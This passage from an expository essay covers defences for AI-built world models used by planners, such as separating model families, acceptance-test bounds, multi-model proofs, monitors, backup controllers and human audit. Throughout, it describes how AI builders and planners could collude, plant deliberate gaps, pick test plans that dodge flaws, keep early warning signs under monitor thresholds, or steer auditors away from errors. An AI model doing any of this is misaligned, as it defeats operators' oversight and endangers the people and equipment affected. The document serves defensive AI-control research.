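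### Checking one compiler with another

Computer security has an older example of a system inheriting a fault from a related one. A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run, and programmers usually produce a new version of a compiler by running its source code through the old one. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts the code for adding the backdoor and for copying that code into later versions. Every later compiler in the line therefore adds the backdoor too, and reading the source code of either program doesn't reveal it.

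In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler developed a check that uses a second compiler of different origin. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting program should behave as the source code specifies, although its machine instructions will differ from the suspect compiler's. The tester then uses this program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden trick, the output should match it bit for bit. The second compiler can be slow and crude, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trick.

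The same idea supports using a second family, even a weak one, to check a builder. But Wheeler's method works because the source code determines the correct output exactly. A world model can only be checked against the world itself, and two honest builders will never write identical models, so every comparison turns up differences that someone has to investigate. A match is also less informative, because two compilers are unlikely to contain the same backdoor by accident, whereas 48 programs left out the same wall. The method carries over best to constants that follow a public rule, which a second system can check digit by digit.

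### Which roles to separate and what it costs

The operator should first choose a different model family from the builder's for whatever checks the builder's work, including the system that writes the acceptance tests. A checker from another family can catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones, and this helps even if the planner is an ordinary search algorithm. If the planner is a language model, the next step is to choose one from a different family than the builder. A plain search algorithm has no family and no goals of its own, so using one where it is good enough is the simplest way to separate the planner from the builder. The prover can come from any family, because the verifier rejects false proofs.

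If only two model families are available for a builder, a checker and a language-model planner, two of the roles have to share one. A builder and checker from the same family would have the same blind spots. If the checker and planner share a family, the checker could notice an honest mistake by the builder and not report it, so that the planner can exploit it. If the builder and planner share a family, they can coordinate on a gap, but a checker from the other family still has a chance to find it. Which of the last two arrangements is safer depends on how good the checker is. If human engineers or a search algorithm filled one of the roles, no two models would have to share a family.

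*Inherited Weights* points out that renaming a model does not change what it inherited from another model, and that outsiders can measure at least part of this inheritance. Derived models normally keep the original's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, and may reproduce passages that the original memorised. Comparing responses can reveal a model's teacher, as it did for R1. Asking a model to identify itself does not work well. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes open models that often began to call themselves GPT or Claude after training on 1,000 everyday answers from those two, although the answers named no models or companies.

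Model family is only a proxy for how similar two models are in the ways relevant to collusion. The operator can measure that similarity for the actual builder and planner by asking fresh copies of each which omission they would look for first, and by comparing which hazards each forgets when modelling systems that engineers already understand.

The drawback of using a second model family depends on whether it supplies the builder or the planner. Suppose the best model leaves out 5 percent of the relevant hazards when it builds a world model, and the best model from another family leaves out 15 percent. Making the weaker model the builder would triple the number of accidental gaps. Even a planner that isn't colluding could exploit those gaps, so the change could easily do more harm than the collusion it prevents. Making the weaker model the planner mostly costs money, because the proofs remain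 as reliable as before. If its plans earn £380 a day instead of £400, the operator loses about £7,300 a year.

A weaker model used as a checker removes no hazards from the world model and may add some that the builder missed. If the two models' omissions were independent, only 0.75 percent of hazards would escape both. If the weaker model misses everything the builder misses, the figure stays at 5 percent, and the operator has paid for a second model and for engineers to review its false alarms. Before adopting a checker, the operator should therefore measure how many of the builder's known omissions it catches, since a weaker model can differ from the builder mainly by making extra mistakes.

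## Testing the world model and limiting what the planner can exploit

Even if the builder and the planner come from different model families, an ordinary search can find a gap in the world model without any collusion. Operators therefore also need defences that work whether the builder left the gap by mistake or on purpose. They can test the world model where a planner is likely to go and limit the harm an undetected error does.

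### Tests aimed where the planner goes

Aguilar Martín's artificial game Beacon shows how much the choice of tests matters. Two players, each with a hidden type of 0 or 1, take turns choosing between two moves, one that is safe and one that loses the game at once. Which move is safe depends on the player's type and on how many moves it has made. After eight safe moves each, both players guess the other's type, and a player who is right when the other is wrong wins. Guessing is easy for a competent player because a single safe move reveals the type of whoever made it.

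A world model for Beacon has to infer hidden types from the moves a player has seen. Aguilar Martín wrote one by hand that does this correctly until the final round and then gives the wrong type. Two random players both survive to the final round in only one game out of 65,536. An acceptance test of 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games found no mismatches. A planner using this model lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct one.

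Aguilar Martín next replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner that used the true rules. That game reached the final round, and the test found four mismatches in 8,190 checks and rejected the model. A deepest-first search of the game's positions also exposed the error, after 17 positions. The search was quick because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game, which leaves a single path to follow. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error is weak evidence that the model is correct.

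The battery operator could similarly use a search algorithm to find the most profitable plan in the world model, then try that plan on a spare battery. An hour of rapidly alternating between charging and discharging would reveal more than another thousand hours of ordinary logs.

Tian and colleagues recommend their own procedure as a routine test for planners. It involves running the plan after every round of search, and they suggest starting with about 50 problems. The plans have to run in a simulator or in reality, because the world model's own predictions hardly distinguish good plans from bad ones. The best measure they computed from those predictions scored 0.63 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

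Steering the search away from bad plans worked better. A small network infers which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner avoids plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. In the two-room task, this raised the final plan's success rate from 39 to 76 percent, with almost no extra planning time. But the network learns from the same recordings as the world model, so it can't add information about hazards that the recordings lack.

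A test also has to check every part of the model that the planner uses. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 write a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, without telling it which square was hidden. The program predicted the result of every move correctly, so it passed the usual test, but it showed the players the right view of the board only 2 percent of the time. A battery model could also be right about temperatures but wrong about the sensor readings.

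### What a clean test proves

As in the formula for expected harm, *N* independent trials all miss an error that affects a share *ε* of such trials with probability (1 − *ε*)*ᴺ*, which is at most *e*^(−*εN*). Setting this equal to *δ*, the risk of being fooled that the operator is willing to accept, gives a bound. If the model passes, then with confidence 1 − *δ*,

share of trials with an undetected error ≤ ln(1/*δ*)/*N*

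With 2,000 trials and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 0.15 percent. It doesn't depend on the model's size, so it applies to a model of a power grid as well as to one of a board game. It assumes that the test detects every error that occurs in the trials. Errors are easy to detect in a game with exact rules, but noise in a thermometer's readings may hide a small one.

The bound holds only for trials like those in the test. The error in Beacon is within the bound because it affects only 0.0015 percent of random games, but it affects every game between competent players. In a game with at most *b* choices per move and *d* moves, a planner can reach a faulty part of the model up to *bᵈ* times as often as random players do. For Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, this factor is 3⁸, or 6,561. A test that finds no errors in 8,000 random games limits the error to at most 0.037 percent of random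 games. Multiplying that by 6,561 gives more than 100 percent, so the test sets no limit on the share of a planner's games that the error could affect.

Including planned games in the tests solves part of this problem. If a share *λ* of the tests comes from a trusted planner, the error in that planner's games is at most ln(1/*δ*)/(*λN*). If the trusted planner plays half of 8,000 poker games, the limit is 0.075 percent. A single planned game was enough in Beacon only because every competent game reaches the error. The limit applies only to the trusted planner's games, since another capable planner might play differently.

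### Testers that do not cooperate with the builder

If the planner that will use the world model also proposes the test plans, and it is colluding with the builder, it can choose plans that avoid the gap. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating anything. Aguilar Martín's trusted planner avoided the problem of biased test plans because it used the true rules, so the model under test had no influence on what was tested.

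An operator can come close to this by using an ordinary search algorithm to generate the test plans, perhaps along with a planner from another model family. The operator should also test the exact plan it intends to run. A fixed plan can't avoid the gap in the trial and use it later unless its actions depend on something that differs between the trial and the real run, such as the date or the behaviour of the grid. Using real grid data in the trial makes the two harder to tell apart.

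Suppose instead that the planner writes a new plan every day, and the operator tries a randomly chosen tenth of them on spare batteries before use. A planner that uses the gap once has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. If it has to use the gap on 30 days to achieve anything, that chance falls to about 4 percent. Random trials are much better at catching repeated abuse than a single act of sabotage.

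Wang and colleagues note that an evaluator's results are more valuable when the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates, and that components that share data and internal representations can fail together. A tester who works only from the builder's source documents may miss whatever those documents omit.

### Tests fixed after submission

The 0.15 percent bound requires the builder to finish the world model before anyone draws the test. A builder that knows the trials can write a model that is right on all 2,000 and wrong elsewhere. Aguilar Martín proves a weaker bound that holds even then, for every program of up to *ℓ* bits:

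share of trials with an undetected error ≤ [(*ℓ* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)]/*N*

For a program of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, reaching 0.15 percent takes about 4.6 million trials. Drawing the test late gives the same assurance with 2,000 trials.

To let outsiders check this, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of the submitted model, then pick the trials using random numbers that a public source releases afterwards. Dalrymple's original thesis mentions such a source for a related purpose, checking proofs that rely on random sampling.

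Repeated attempts weaken the test. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments with the omitted chess-like rule, each new batch of 120 games had a 4.6 percent chance of missing the rule. The language model could face up to seven batches and stopped as soon as it passed one, so the chance that at least one of the seven would miss the rule was about 28 percent. Six of 20 programs from the smaller model passed without the rule. An operator who allows 20 submissions can compensate by dividing *δ* by 20, which raises the bound from 0.15 to 0.30 percent with 2,000 trials.

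### A reference more reliable than the model

Every acceptance test needs something to compare the model with. Schwoebel and colleagues accepted AI-written programs if they ran without breaking declared rules, such as limits on the values a variable can take. All the programs written by a small language model passed, although none handled every case correctly. A model can therefore satisfy every rule people wrote down and still be wrong.

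Aguilar Martín could test world models against the true rules of each game, and the battery operator can test against real cells. A power grid operator can't cause a blackout to test a prediction, so they have to combine tests of single components with records of past disturbances and results from detailed simulators. A simulator built from the same literature as the world model may share its omissions, and testing against it would not reveal them. An operator with a less reliable reference has to allow for more errors that testing missed.

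### Plans that are safe in several models

The operator can allow for such errors by accepting a plan only if it is provably safe in all of several world models. Suppose the operator has the faulty battery model and another whose builder included the extra heat. The safety proof for rapid alternation works in the first model but fails in the second, so the planner must use its £400-a-day plan, which avoids rapid alternation. One honestly built model is enough to block the dangerous plan, and the operator doesn't have to know which model that is.

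Adding a model to the set can only rule plans out. A dishonest builder therefore can't get a dangerous plan accepted by contributing a model, but it can make planning too cautious to be useful. Suppose a third model wrongly predicts that ordinary use warms the cells by 4 degrees per step. Under that model, continuous use would take them to 65 degrees, so the planner has to rest the batteries about a quarter of the time, and income falls to about £300 a day. An operator who is losing money might throw out all the pessimistic models, including the correct one. Testing a spare cell for a few hours would show which prediction to drop.

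A single model can include the same caution as Knightian uncertainty. For example, it might specify only that rapid alternation warms the cells by between 1 and 6 degrees per step, and the plan has to be safe throughout that range. If each step warms the cells by *h* degrees, they settle at 25 + 10*h* degrees, so continuous alternation is safe only if *h* is at most 3. The proof fails until somebody measures the heating and narrows the range to values no higher than 3.

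An operator could require a wide range by default for any pattern of use the data don't cover. The builder would then need measurements to remove a danger from the model, whereas without this requirement it would only have to leave the danger out. This is probably the best protection against omissions nobody has thought of, although it works only for quantities the model represents.

Requiring a plan to be safe in every conceivable model would block every plan, so the operator has to decide which models are plausible enough to count. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is true. Averaging the members' estimates of the probability of harm can dangerously understate the risk. If nine members expect no harm and the tenth expects certain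 harm, the average is only 10 percent, even if the tenth is right. Using the highest estimate avoids this problem because it is never below the estimate from the true theory.

When some theories are more plausible than others, the paper uses the estimate of the theory *τ* with the largest value of

*P*(*τ* given the data) × *P*(harm given *τ* and the proposed action)

A theory with a probability of one in a million that predicts certain harm scores 0.000001. A theory with a probability of one half that predicts a 1 percent chance of harm scores 0.005, so the far-fetched theory doesn't block the plan. The paper proves that, with enough independent observations, the chosen theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires the true theory to be in the set with a prior probability above zero, and it doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

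The set may also contain no model that includes the danger, as with the wall missing from all 48 of Bai and Xiong's programs.

### When models agree and are wrong

Many planners use disagreement between models as a warning. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), pessimistic planners penalise actions whose outcomes are uncertain, often measuring uncertainty by how widely several models' predictions spread. One common form is

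adjusted reward = predicted reward − *λ* × uncertainty

where a larger *λ* makes the planner more cautious. This puts a price on uncertainty but doesn't forbid it, so a sufficiently profitable plan can still win. And if all the models leave out the same heat, the measured uncertainty is zero.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) shows that disagreement between models can fail to warn of prediction errors. Khan and Šiljak trained three models to predict how a block moves when a simulated arm pushes it, then made the floor slippery. The models' errors about the block's position rose to 2.79 times their usual size, but their disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. None of the models used information about how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so none could detect the change. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the motion, raised disagreement more than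 any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak conclude that training a more varied set of such models would not solve the problem, because they still would not use that information.

Disagreement is more useful for deciding what to measure. In *D-World* (2026), a robot's planner can try an action in several simulations with different physical parameters. If the results differ, the robot has reason to run an informative test before doing anything delicate. If they agree, the action tolerates the variations tried, but perhaps not others.

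### Staying close to tested conditions

An operator can also forbid plans that go too far beyond what it has tested. Limits on single actions did not help in Tian and colleagues' robot-arm task, so the limits should also cover patterns of actions. Last year the batteries switched from charging to discharging about once a day. The operator might at first allow four switches a day, test eight on spare cells, and raise the limit if nothing unexpected happens. In the meantime, it gives up some income from fast responses. The operator also has to limit the right quantity, since a limit on switching does not prevent a danger that depends on humidity.

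Another approach, quantilization, chooses at random from a trusted class of good plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose engineers would consider 1,000 plans reasonable, and one of them exploits a gap. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan may well choose that one. If the operator picks at random from the top 100, the chance of choosing it is at most 1 percent. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

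This safety lowers the average score, and the risk adds up over repeated draws. If the operator draws a plan every day for a year, a 1 percent risk per draw becomes a 97 percent chance of picking the bad plan at least once. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. To prevent collusion, the 1,000 plans must not come from the planner, because it could fill the list with plans that use the gap.

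Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a plan may run before the operator has to verify it again. This makes the proof easier, because the proof has to cover less time, and gives the operator regular chances to correct the world model. The limit has to be shorter than the time the harm takes to occur, which is 35 minutes for the overheating cells.

### Monitors and backup controllers

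If a dangerous plan still gets through, the monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can switch to a backup controller once observations differ too much from the world model's predictions. Khan and Šiljak's experiment supports comparing predictions with observations instead of relying on agreement between models. On the slippery floor, prediction error roughly doubled even as the models disagreed less.

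Dalrymple's thesis recommends checking especially the claims that the safety proof relies on. The battery proof relied on the temperature staying at or below 35 degrees. A cell that starts at 35 degrees reaches 39 after five minutes of rapid alternation, so a monitor that checks this claim can raise the alarm half an hour before the cell passes 55 degrees. If the backup controller then needs 15 minutes to stop the alternation, the cell reaches about 49 degrees before it starts to cool. A monitor that watched only the 55-degree limit would react too late.

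Sensitive monitors raise false alarms. With a reading every five minutes and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the backup controller would take over about twice a week. If the errors are independent, requiring two bad readings in a row reduces this to about once every nine and a half years and delays a real alarm by only five minutes. But a builder that knows the threshold might choose a gap whose early signs stay below it.

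Switching the main controller off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving self-driving car. Suddenly disconnecting a large battery could also destabilise the grid. The backup therefore has to bring the system to a safe state by itself. Dalrymple's thesis describes a backup that performs less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations. Ammann's later version would certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system. If the backup's proof uses the same faulty heat equation, the backup may fail along with the main controller. The backup's model should make weaker assumptions and preferably be built by someone else.

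Bengio and colleagues likewise require a cautious default action for their honest predictor wherever declining to act carries its own risk. They also set separate limits on the risk of each answer and of the whole deployment. Having both limits matters for controllers that act often, because small risks add up.

### Harms that a monitor cannot stop

A monitor can prevent harm only if the alarm and the backup together take less time than the harm does. A short circuit can destroy a cell in seconds. A controller that sends secret data to an outside server does irreversible damage with one message. Other harms, such as cancer that a new chemical causes decades later, give no early signal. The operator has to prevent these harms before the plan runs, if necessary by giving the controller no means of causing them. A dishonest builder has good reason to prefer gaps that lead to harms of this kind.

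The monitor also depends on its sensors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that an agent might seek out situations where harm occurs but the records don't show it. The battery's temperature sensors should therefore report directly to the monitor, through a channel the main controller can't alter. The monitor should also have sensors for things the world model leaves out, such as gas from damaged cells, because checking predictions can't reveal a change in something the model never predicts.

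### Human audit of assumptions

People still have to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, and their time is limited. Suppose a grid model contains 20,000 assumptions and an engineer needs five minutes to check each one. A full audit would take about 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one engineer. If AI agents revise a tenth of the model every week, keeping up would take more than four engineers working full time. Spot checks can't replace a full audit, because a random 5 percent sample has only a 5 percent chance of including a single faulty assumption.

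The proof can reduce the number of assumptions an engineer has to check, because it uses only some of them. The battery proof needs the starting temperature, the cooling rate and the claim that every kind of use warms the cells by one degree per step. The engineer can compare these with the plan, which rapidly reverses the current at full power for hours, and test whether the one-degree claim holds under those conditions. It doesn't, because the model omits the extra heat that rapid reversals produce.

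For a large system, even the list of assumptions used in one proof may be too long to read. Ammann wants tools that point auditors to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that record where each choice came from, so that a small team can oversee many more AI agents. If the AI system that decides what auditors see is a copy of the one that built the world model, it might direct their attention away from a gap in that model. Operators should use a different model family for these tools, and let auditors also inspect parts of the world model that the tools did not select.

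### Which defences to adopt first

The defences below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive for the battery operator. The order would differ for a system that is harder to experiment on.

| Defence | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing tests after submission | Almost none | The builder can't predict the draw, and the planner stays in conditions like those tested |
| Trying planned actions on spare cells | A few cells and some hours | The trial reaches the same gaps as the real plan, and the cells behave like those in use |
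| Monitor and backup controller | Sensors and a second controller | Warning signs appear in time, and the backup doesn't share the error |
| Limits on untested patterns | Lost income until tests extend the limits | The limits concern the quantities that matter |
| Safety in several world models | More builders, longer proofs and lost income | At least one model includes the danger |
| Human audit | Months of expert time | People can recognise a bad assumption when they see it |

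The tests that take little effort are worth running on every world model. Where harm develops slowly and the operator can reverse it, the next priority is a monitor, because a monitor can catch a danger that nobody predicted. Where one mistake would be irreversible, the operator should prioritize strict limits on untested actions over a monitor, and have auditors spend most of their time on the assumptions behind those actions.
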